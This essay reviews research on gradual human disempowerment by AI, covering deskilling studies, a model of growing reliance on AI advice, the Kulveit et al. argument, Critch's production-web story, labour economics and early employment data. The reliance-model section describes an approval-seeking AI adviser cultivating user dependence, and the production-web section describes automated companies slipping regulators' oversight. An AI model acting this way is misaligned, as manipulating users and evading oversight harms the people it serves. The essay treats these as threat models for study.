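The best-known clinical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. It compared 795 colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 they performed without it in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

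A drop of 6 percentage points among experienced doctors in a few months is alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so a heavier workload could explain part of the decline. It's also unclear whether the doctors had lost an ability or got used to paying less attention.

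Randomized experiments give better evidence of cause, though mostly about skills people are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports one with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students who practised without AI, but scored 17 percent lower than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and was designed not to reveal answers. They solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly than the students without AI, and the two groups' exam scores did not differ significantly.

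Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and were not significantly faster at the programming task. Participants who asked the AI to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

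These results support one step of the 2023 argument, that people can learn less when they let AI do the work. They also show that the harm depends on how people use AI and how developers design it. Russell would probably reply that teachers and exams make students accept hints instead of answers, and that adults without a practical reason to learn might not choose the tutor. None of these experiments tests that. They lasted from about an hour to a few months and measured particular skills. A society's capacity to govern itself is much broader, and could survive the loss of many individual skills, as it survived the decline of mental arithmetic.

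### A model of growing reliance

People can also lose influence to an adviser just by getting used to following its suggestions. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only talk, so that nothing happens unless a person acts on what it says. He argues that people may ignore it less and less often, so being able to ignore it may not keep them safe.

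He represents reliance as the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). After each round of advice, it changes as follows:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − old reliance) slows growth as less independent behaviour remains. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a person's reliance rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.185, then about 0.257. With steady use, it approaches η/(η + δ), or about 0.67. If the adviser stopped building reliance, reliance would fall by 5 percent of its current value each round and halve in about 14 rounds.

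Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. In his simplest example, a person left alone would always choose a difficult but worthwhile task, but the adviser can steer them towards an easy, worthless one. At 30 percent reliance, they can guarantee only 70 percent of the value they could have secured alone. They may get more if the adviser is kind, but the extra depends on the adviser. The definition fits the voters with a trustworthy AI, who live well but cannot guarantee it themselves.

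An adviser that earns approval from its users may have a reason to build reliance, because people who already defer to it question its answers less. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units because it is slightly less helpful. It also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, and the adviser values each round 5 percent less than the one before. The later gains total about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and about 0.102 in a session of 16, so the same AI with the same goal would send the message only in the longer session.

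The exact threshold comes from numbers Oberman chose for illustration, and he doesn't estimate how fast real people become reliant. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is a traffic jam and picks a different route. Leaving them out probably makes advice look more threatening than it is, since people often learn from it.

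On the other hand, the model excludes skill loss, which could make matters worse. Oberman always compares people with what they could have done alone at the start, although he acknowledges that this ability may decline with disuse. His example of a driver involves both reliance and skill loss. After a year of following directions, she no longer overrules them and can't reconstruct the route herself. In the model, wiping the adviser's memory between sessions could restore her independence, but she still wouldn't know the route. Similarly, the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas in the procedures that Budzyń and colleagues counted, even though they had no AI to defer to during them.

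## Why institutions serve people while they depend on them

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from institutions' dependence on people, whereas enfeeblement is about people coming to depend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions treat people tolerably well largely because they need them.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues organize their argument as six claims. The table below shortens them and adds what would count against each.

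| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Societal systems broadly produce outcomes that people want | Empirical, once someone says what "broadly" means | Evidence that what most people want has little effect on outcomes |
| They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they rely on human labour and thought | Empirical and causal | Institutions that need people but treat them badly, or treat people well without needing them |
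| If they rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken, and outcomes might drift from what people want | Forecast | Law, property or moral concern that protects people after the need has gone |
| Where the systems already reward bad outcomes, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively | Forecast, with present-day examples | AI that makes bad incentives easier to correct |
| The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in others | Empirical | Systems that reliably correct one another |
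| If they become misaligned together, people will probably become disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe | Forecast and value judgement | A stable outcome in which people keep a small but secure share |

Researchers could start checking the empirical claims today. The forecasts are harder to check, and they vary in strength. Kulveit and colleagues say only that societal systems *might* drift away from what people want, but they think growing misalignment would *probably* end in disempowerment. Predicting disempowerment therefore requires two more assumptions. The first is that firms and states will replace people, which the argument from competition supports. The second is that nothing else will protect people once institutions no longer need them, although law, property or moral concern might.

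A long argument can also look stronger than it is. Someone who gave each of the six claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together only about a 26 percent chance. The claim about bad incentives is probably optional, because people could lose influence even if AI didn't make existing problems worse, and dropping it raises the figure to about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but this is why the causal claim about dependence matters so much. If it is false, the forecast that alignment will weaken loses most of its support.

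### Why people can buy coffee

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how implicit alignment works. A coffee roaster does her job because people want coffee and can pay for it, and she doesn't have to care about their happiness. The economy responds to what people want only to the extent that they can pay, and most people can pay because somebody finds their work useful.

If AI takes over an accountant's job, she will want coffee as much as before but have less money to spend on it, so the roaster will have less reason to supply her. If her former employer spends the savings on computer chips and electricity, investors will build chip factories and power stations instead of coffee shops. The market might be as efficient as ever, and nobody would have decided that the accountant should go without coffee. She would also lose boycotts as a means of explicit alignment, because a company loses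 no sales when people who can't afford its product refuse to buy it.

However, people can also get money by owning shares. A commenter on the forum post presenting the paper by Kulveit and colleagues agreed that society's alignment probably relies on human labour and thought. But he expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders, who could spend it as they liked. If the accountant owned enough shares, she could still buy coffee. She would then depend on courts and governments to respect her property, even though she contributed nothing except ownership.

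"Reliance on people" also covers two separate mechanisms. An institution that needs people has an incentive to keep them healthy and cooperative. An institution that people operate also takes on some of their values, whatever its incentives. For example, a tax officer may give a widow an extra month to pay, and a soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing the officer and the soldier with AI would remove both mechanisms. Developers might be able to restore the second by training AI to show mercy or refuse unlawful orders, but that training wouldn't restore the first, because the institution still wouldn't need people's work.

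### Pensioners, disabled people and the law

Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners and severely disabled people, even though many of them can't work. So needing people's work can't be the only reason institutions serve them. Either these groups have some other kind of leverage, or something besides dependence protects them.

Pensioners have plenty of leverage. They vote, and many own houses or savings. Younger workers are also counting on pensions of their own, so a government that abolished pensions would anger both groups. How governments treat pensioners is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat people without leverage.

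Someone with a severe disability who has never worked and cannot vote or campaign is a better test. Her parents and carers may work and vote on her behalf, and healthy people may support disability benefits because they or their children could need them. But many people also support care for strangers whose condition they have no reason to fear for themselves, presumably because they think abandoning such people would be wrong.

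The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could protect people who have little to offer. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a blog post written long before the 2025 paper, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't expect to have many useful skills, so they mostly want the locals to respect their property. Hanson argues in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that robots would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees. He assumes that robots gain power gradually and peacefully, and that the same law governs their dealings with each other and with people. Robots that robbed humans would then risk weakening the law that protects them from other robots.

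The argument from law is a rival to implicit alignment, because law would protect people even if robots needed nothing from them. But this works only if the powerful keep treating everyone as part of the same legal order. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to the argument, describes law as an arrangement in which a large group stands ready to crush anyone who tries to dominate the weak. The arrangement fails if most of that group, weighted by power, decides to dominate the weak itself. People are probably safe if the group holds back for reasons that would apply to any kind of agent, but if it holds back because of empathy or conformism, AI might not hold back.

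Nazi Germany showed how quickly legal protection can fail. Murder remained illegal, but Hitler authorized the killing of disabled patients in a private letter, and doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 people before he halted the gassings in August 1941. Three weeks earlier, the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen had denounced the killings from his pulpit. Hitler may have stopped partly because the regime was at war and wanted the loyalty of Catholic soldiers and workers, although historians disagree about how much the protest mattered. Doctors secretly continued to kill patients with drugs and starvation.

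The protesters cared about the patients, but the regime had a reason to listen because it needed the protesters' cooperation. This suggests a way to reconcile the 2025 argument with the treatment of pensioners and disabled people. People have power when institutions depend on them, and their values influence whom they use it to protect. If they had no moral concern for others, society might look after only its workers.

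Moral concern could also survive after people lost their leverage. An unemployed population might still care about disabled people, and so might the few people who owned or governed everything. It is hard to say whether concern alone would be enough, because every society that has looked after people who couldn't work has needed the work of others.

Dependence also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended heavily on enslaved people but treated them with extreme cruelty, because they could force them to work. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to provide what others need. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population in the 1340s, labour became scarce, and wages rose over the following decades even though Parliament tried to hold them down by law. Labour was scarce in much of eastern Europe too, but landlords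 there eventually bound peasants to the land.

The central premise, that institutions serve people because they need them, is too strong as stated. Dependence helps align institutions with people's interests where people are free to refuse and able to organize. Even this weaker claim gives people in free societies a reason to worry about AI, because the right to refuse work gives them little leverage if nobody wants their work.

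### A condition nobody has observed

Kulveit and colleagues say that people find implicit alignment hard to appreciate because they have never seen its absence. No economy, state or culture has ever operated without people, which may explain why earlier writers paid little attention to the mechanism. It also means that nobody has seen a fully independent institution neglect people, so the claim about dependence rests on partial cases, such as states that live off oil revenue instead of taxes. The reader who expected shareholders to benefit from AI also thought the paper needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

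Studying governments that need fewer people could mislead in either direction. Suppose a government needs only 1 percent of its population, as engineers and soldiers. They might refuse to work for a government that let their parents and friends among the other 99 percent starve. In that case, replacing the last 1 percent would matter more than replacing everyone before them, and the study would underestimate the danger. But the engineers and soldiers might instead become a privileged caste who cared little about anyone else, and most people would have lost their protection long before the government stopped needing people.

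A government that depends only partly on its people can also treat them worse than one that doesn't need them at all. A regime that lives off oil still has to fear rivals and coups, so it may spend heavily on repression. A government with loyal robot soldiers might be secure enough to leave people alone. The past is therefore an uncertain guide to how such a government would behave. It would still be unattractive, since people would have no way to stop it if it changed its mind.

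### How much control people have now

In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), the policy researcher David Manheim objected that people can lose only the control they already have. He argues that even in a liberal democracy, a majority cannot reliably make a company close a data centre and stop running a particular AI model, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. He thinks a supermajority probably couldn't either, and certainly not quickly. Companies already ignore laws, and power is already concentrated in few hands, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

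*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned". Its author complains that Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how they reached this conclusion, and that in a footnote they seem to retreat to the weaker claim that the systems have some degree of alignment. The essay cites a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy issues by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who concluded that most citizens generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organized interests.

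The essay also argues that American institutions were failing people before AI arrived. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy groups rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. Changes in the population could explain some of this, and the figures don't show what schools were trying to achieve. But the American economy relied on workers throughout those years, so the decline in literacy is at least a reminder that institutions can depend on people and still serve them badly.

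Manheim's objection is about control, while "fairly aligned" is a claim about outcomes, and people can get what they want without controlling anything. Most city dwellers have clean water, for example, though few could name the person in charge of it. Gilens and Page acknowledged that ordinary citizens often get the policies they favour, because wealthier citizens happen to favour them too. If their analysis is right, explicit alignment is weak in the United States. That leaves more for implicit alignment to explain, because voting can't account for everything the government does for ordinary people.

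Shared human interests could also partly explain why institutions serve people. An official who breathes the city's air has a reason to keep it clean, even if he doesn't need anyone else's work or votes. These shared interests would remain if AI replaced workers, and would disappear only if it also replaced the officials and owners who make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over decisions too, but replacing only workers might be less dangerous than their argument suggests.

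A more useful baseline is how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. If half the world's coffee drinkers switched to tea, many coffee growers would soon have to plant something else, even without a new law. By this measure, people collectively have a great deal of influence over the economy today, although it's spread very unevenly and they can't order a data centre to close. Their influence would fall if production came to depend more on the demands of automated companies. Unlike Manheim's example, this measure would also distinguish a loss of human influence from a transfer of influence between humans. When a majority fails to close a data centre, the judges, legislators and owners who prevail are still people, though the distinction may be little comfort to someone with no influence either way.

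David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to Manheim that AI had already played a part in disempowerment over the past couple of years. He thinks the process goes back further if one includes other technologies that model people and turn money into influence, possibly including algorithmic trading and marketing. He is inclined to see gradual disempowerment as a continuation of historical trends, but says his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once humans become redundant.

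This disagreement affects what would count as evidence. If Krueger is right, researchers should be able to measure the decline now, and Manheim can fairly ask how much of it AI has caused. On Duvenaud's view, researchers may learn very little from current trends, because the worst losses come after institutions stop needing people. The six claims fit Duvenaud's view better, since they begin with systems that work fairly well because they rely on people, but his view is also harder to test before it's too late.

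### The production web

The economic part of this argument was already in print in March 2021, when the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells several versions of a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that can supply one another with everything they need. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant, in which different people may lead at different times and the others keep going if someone wanders off.

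Critch describes three versions of a story in which competitive pressure to produce leads to human extinction. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with engineers. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and countries relax their regulations to attract the companies. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company wouldn't be enough to prevent extinction, because another could take its place.

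Critch and Russell (2023) retell the production web story in *TASRA*, a taxonomy that classifies risks by who is accountable for them. They place it in the category where no single group is responsible. The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions and soon does most of their work. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on human workers fall behind, and eventually almost all of them automate or close. People benefit at first, because goods are cheap and many workers receive generous severance packages.

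Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it's faster. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight form a network with robotic manufacturers that eventually needs nothing from outside. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human executives. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their own boards can't tell whether they are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, so less of what they do benefits people, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the best case, people manage to shut the network down and then face decades of hardship.

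In Critch and Russell's account of the disaster, AI spreads while it is useful, competition leads institutions to hand over control, and people fail to agree on when to slow down. Once companies no longer need human workers or customers, they have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". This implies that needing workers and customers had given them such an incentive, which is the economic half of implicit alignment. Critch and Russell published their account in the same month as the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues.

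In a faster version of the story from 2021, automated organizations build free houses for much of humanity and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. The organizations are generous because people could still get in their way. Once the organizations have built their own well-defended factories, they no longer need anyone's goodwill.

Critch and Russell also offer several comparisons. One is with colonies that started out dependent on a home country, became self-sufficient and then revolted. But independence only removes a restraint on harming the former rulers and doesn't create a motive to harm them. The United States, for example, became one of Britain's main trading partners. Their comparison with algal blooms doesn't require a motive, because algae live on sunlight and seawater and can poison swimmers as a side effect. They also mention ants that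 feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees. The ants illustrate people's dependence on AI, which makes it harder for people to leave after AI companies have stopped depending on them.

The companies in the story have shareholders who need drinking water and would presumably object if their companies used it all up. Critch and Russell address this by making the software's goals opaque, and those goals turn out to conflict with human survival. Their disaster therefore relies on something close to misaligned AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want an argument that doesn't depend on misalignment.

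Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people lose leverage as institutions come to need them less, so a company that still employed a tenth of its former staff could already have less reason to treat people well. In the production web, the decisive change comes when the companies need nothing more from people. The 2025 argument is easier to test, because researchers can look for small losses of influence before automation is complete.

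The earlier stories cover governments in much less detail. Their regulators lose track of the companies or weaken the rules to attract business, but the stories don't explain that a state might neglect its citizens because it no longer needs their taxes or military service. In the 2021 story, automated organizations influence public opinion through their own news sites, but this is manipulation by powerful companies and doesn't involve a culture that no longer relies on human minds.

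The idea of implicit alignment in the economy had already been argued, with a mechanism, in 2023, and Critch's 2021 version contains most of the same reasoning. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 used "ascended economy" to describe a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values. Kulveit and colleagues turned this idea into a general explanation of why institutions serve people, and extended it to states and cultures. The extension needs its own evidence, because governments and cultures depend on people in different ways than companies do.

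## Loss of economic influence when AI replaces workers

People influence an economy by working and by spending money. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 percent of US GDP pays for labour and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Most people's spending depends on their wages, so if AI replaced workers and wages collapsed, both kinds of influence would weaken.

The two figures overlap. A nurse's salary counts towards the 60 percent when the hospital pays her and towards the 70 percent when she spends it on rent. Neither figure measures influence precisely. The 70 percent includes medical care paid for by insurers or the government, which American statisticians count as consumer spending. People also make the investment and government decisions behind the remaining 30 percent.

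Workers also influence companies by choosing where to work. A tobacco company may have to pay a chemist extra because many chemists would rather work elsewhere, which makes cigarettes slightly less profitable. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful industries could easily use competent AI instead.

People who have money can still lose economic influence if they stop deciding how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI pick staff, suppliers and investments, and consumers to rely on its recommendations. If a shopper buys whatever her AI assistant suggests, her own tastes have less effect on what companies produce.

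### Giving up on human skills early

Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI, and so do AI's ease of copying and lighter regulation. The difference in regulation can lead a firm to choose AI even when a person would work for less than the AI costs. If a worker takes home 70 but costs her employer 100 after taxes and social contributions, AI priced at 80 saves the employer money. A government could remove that advantage by changing its taxes, but AI would still have the advantage of being easy to copy.

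"Anticipatory disinvestment" is the pressure with the least precedent in the 2023 overview. When firms and individuals expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the human skills for it, and they put the money into AI instead. Skilled people then become scarce and firms need AI more, so expecting AI to take over the task helps make it happen.

Russell and Hendrycks had already argued that people would stop learning once machines could do the work. Anticipatory disinvestment, in which people cut back on training because they expect AI to replace workers, can start earlier and could do damage even if the forecast is wrong. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists. If medical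 schools had followed his advice, the shortage would have been worse, and hospitals might have felt forced to use AI that wasn't ready.

A shortage of radiologists would raise their pay, which should attract new students. But this correction is slow when training takes ten years, and it fails if students think the high pay will end before they qualify. Expected automation is therefore most likely to deter people from entering professions that require long training. A web designer who can learn a new tool in a month has little to lose by waiting to see what AI can do.

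### Richer, with a smaller share

A hypothetical economy can show how relative disempowerment might turn into absolute disempowerment. At first the economy produces 100 units of goods a year, and workers receive 60 of them in wages. After AI arrives, the economy produces 1,000 units a year, and workers receive 100 in wages and government transfers combined. Workers' basic needs are 15 plots of land for food and housing, plus 30 units of other goods. Renting a plot initially costs one unit a year.

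| | Before AI | After AI, same land price | After AI, land price up fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Workers' wages plus transfers | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Workers' share of output | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Land they could rent with their whole income | 60 plots | 100 plots | 20 plots |
| Cost of basic needs | 45 | 45 | 105 |
| Left after basic needs | 15 | 55 | −5 |

If the land price stays the same, workers are two-thirds richer than before but relatively disempowered. Their spending has fallen from as much as 60 percent of the economy's output to at most 10 percent, so a builder choosing between apartments and data centres has much less reason to consider them.

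If land becomes five times as expensive, the same workers can no longer meet their basic needs, so they are absolutely disempowered. Someone with more money has outbid them for land, even though their income hasn't fallen and nothing has been taken from them. They stop being able to meet their needs when land reaches about 4.7 times its original price. Halving the price of manufactured goods would help by lowering the cost of basic needs in the last column to 90, but if land became seven times as expensive, workers couldn't meet their needs even if everything else were free.

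Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials because they can use them more productively. They also worry that companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. A factory that makes hearing aids needs enough paying customers to cover its fixed costs, so it could close if people spend less. Products that take mostly cheap AI thinking to create could remain plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that offers engaging virtual worlds and drugs that make people feel good, but where necessities are hard to afford.

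The fivefold price rise is an assumption, and the past two centuries give some reason to doubt it. Farmers learned to grow far more food on each hectare, and people in rich countries now spend a much smaller share of their income on food than their ancestors did. AI might increase yields or make energy cheaper. But those improvements would have to keep up with demand from a machine economy that might double many times, while the Earth's surface area stayed the same.

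### The economics in 2017

Economists had worked out much of this argument before Kulveit and colleagues, who cite some of their work. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model machines that are perfect substitutes for workers:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Output depends on capital and on the total of human and machine labour. People and machines do the same work, so they earn the same wage, which equals what one more unit of labour would add to output. Adding machines makes labour more plentiful relative to capital, so wages fall and the owners of capital gain what existing workers lose.

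For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, a common textbook assumption that gives half of all income to labour. With 100 units of capital and 100 people, output is 100 and people earn 50. Adding 300 machine workers, each doing the work of one person, doubles output to 200, but people now earn only 25. If investors then increase capital to 400 units, output reaches 400 and people earn 50 again, but their share of income has fallen from a half to an eighth.

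That recovery depends on investors being able to produce more capital. If production needs land instead, people's earnings stay at 25 and landowners keep the gain. Korinek and Stiglitz add that even if wages don't fall, workers may be worse off because they must compete for land to live on. They had described both the middle and the last column of the toy economy, without calling either disempowerment.

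Korinek and Stiglitz also consider what would happen if people didn't own the AI systems, or couldn't control them. People would benefit at first, because AI would be very productive and mostly use materials that people have little interest in, such as silicon. Later, AI systems would push up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford them. The population might shrink without anyone starving, because people would decide they couldn't afford enough children. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest banning people from selling their land and energy rights to AI systems, because a high price might tempt people to sell. They note that all this assumes AI systems would respect property rights.

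These results depend on machines being perfect substitutes for people. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, Albrecht examines the assumptions economists need to conclude that labour's share of income will fall to zero, including how easily machines can replace workers. If patients insist on human nurses and parents on human teachers, and someone can afford to pay them, wages in those jobs could rise as society gets richer, and labour might keep a substantial share.

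Korinek and Stiglitz treat falling wages mainly as a problem of distribution, which a government could solve by taxing landowners' gains, though they do not analyze the politics of such a tax. Kulveit and colleagues add little to the economics of this, but they treat income as a form of influence. On their account, even workers who receive generous transfers lose much of their say over what the economy produces.

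### Would people own the AI?

Workers in the toy economy receive only 100 of the 1,000 units produced. If the other 900 go to people, humanity as a whole has lost nothing. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put this objection to David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, in an interview recorded in August 2025. Wiblin said that if people own all the AI, its profits will flow back to them and make them richer and more powerful than ever. He asked why that wasn't strong protection.

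Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they missed out on most of the new wealth. He added that kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He imagined a small group of people who formally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but don't produce anything or understand what is going on. These owners might not be able to count on others to respect their property rights.

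In the interview, Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy runs short of something basic, such as land or power. A family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of digital minds that seem more deserving. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" to rule out people collecting a small rent forever. He assumes that growth will eventually hit a physical limit and that whoever enforces property rights by then will have little loyalty to human owners, but his argument doesn't require AI systems to own anything.

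*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), made the same comparison with the aristocracy eight months before the 2025 paper. Millidge argues that industrialization created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and that most of the growth went to newcomers. Landowners couldn't protect themselves by investing in everything, just as nobody today can buy a share of every start-up. They also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of the land, because the industrialists knew more about what a factory would earn. Millidge expects AI agents likewise to keep some of the wealth they create, invest it and gradually outgrow their human owners.

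Millidge considers it "essentially mathematically impossible" for the original owners to keep their share unless they capture all new value, because even a 1 percent leak compounds. But how fast their share shrinks depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people start by owning everything, the economy doubles ten times, and AI agents keep all the growth on what they already own. If 1 percent of the growth on human-owned capital leaks to the agents, people still own about 95 percent of an economy roughly a thousand times as large. If half of it leaks, they own less than 6 percent, although they are about 58 times as rich as before. Millidge thinks that existing owners usually capture less than half of new value, and he agrees that people may live far better even as their share shrinks.

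Industrialists could own factories, but AI systems cannot legally own property today, so whatever shareholders fail to capture goes to founders, managers and customers, who are mostly human. Millidge's argument about dilution therefore assumes independent AI agents that can accumulate wealth. He concedes that businesses have little direct reason to build such agents, and expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy.

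Another of Millidge's arguments applies even if AI owns nothing. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business and can concentrate on it. Someone with a pension fund may own small stakes in 500 companies without being able to name half of them. If AI ran those companies faster than any person could follow, people might lose control long before they lost ownership. This seems to be his strongest reply, because it is based on a weakness of ownership that already exists.

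A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replied that AI managers would be no problem if people could make them reliably loyal. The commenter likened this to an industrial revolution in which many of the industrialists and workers devoted themselves to enriching the aristocrats. The real aristocrats lost ground to people with different interests, so their decline is weak evidence about what would happen to the owners of loyal AI.

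Another commenter objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still rich on average. Others replied that this overlooks the families who lost everything, such as the French royals. Even within England, families' fortunes depended on what they owned. Cheap American grain ruined many owners of farmland in the late nineteenth century, while the Grosvenor family, which owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia, became one of the richest in the country as London grew. This fits Korinek and Stiglitz's result that growth enriches the owners of whatever remains scarce. People who own land or power stations might profit greatly from AI, at least while others respect their property.

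The ownership objection also applies only to people who own something. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, observes that an ordinary American can't invest retirement savings directly in the AI company xAI, but the sultan of Oman can. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum essay, warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste, in which the powerful have less reason to care about everyone else. If a thousand families owned all the AI, humans would still own all of it, but nearly everyone would have lost their economic influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks that worrying about how people divide the wealth may miss the bigger question of why anyone should presume that people will keep it at all.

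### Young workers and the first data

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from American payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

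Companies have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them or cutting their base pay. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps them work. This is consistent with firms investing less in human skills, because people usually learn a profession in their first jobs. It would be anticipatory disinvestment if employers stopped hiring because managers expected AI to do the work soon, but payroll records can't distinguish this from employers stopping because AI already did the work.

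Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they haven't shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education level, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The Harvard economist David Deming blames remote work. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), he says that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT was released. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they control for remote work or leave out technology firms, and it has kept widening.

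Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment in a national survey. Unemployment in this group did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They found some evidence of a link with remote work.

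These two results can both be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a site manager instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation without unemployment rising. This would also fit the growth Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in less exposed jobs. She may have lost the career she wanted, but she still has a wage to spend and an employer who needs her.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed (Bertheau, *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir*, 2026). But *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In Germany, the ifo Institute counted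 14 percent fewer full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations than in 2022, though total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8 percent (Infobae, *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada*, 2026). The EU agency Eurofound examined all 27 member states, grouping jobs by actual AI use, and found no disproportionate effect on young workers.

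Comparing occupations helps show whether AI is behind a fall in youth hiring. In Canada, youth hiring rates fell less in jobs that AI might take over (from 3.2 to 3 percent) than in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4 to 3.3 percent), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Together, the studies suggest that AI may be closing some entry-level jobs to young people in some countries but hasn't yet made workers in general unnecessary.

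The number of people who use AI is an even poorer measure of control. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use it, but that includes both workers who ask a chatbot to polish an email and those who let it choose suppliers.

Labour's share of national income is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues care about, but it is also hard to interpret. They describe the American share as remarkably stable for over a century. Official figures for American businesses, which measure it differently, show a decline after about 2000, long before ChatGPT, so economists couldn't simply attribute a further fall to AI. They also couldn't tell from the share alone who had gained. If it fell from 60 to 50 percent because shareholders received more, influence would have moved from some people to others, and many of the workers might own shares themselves.

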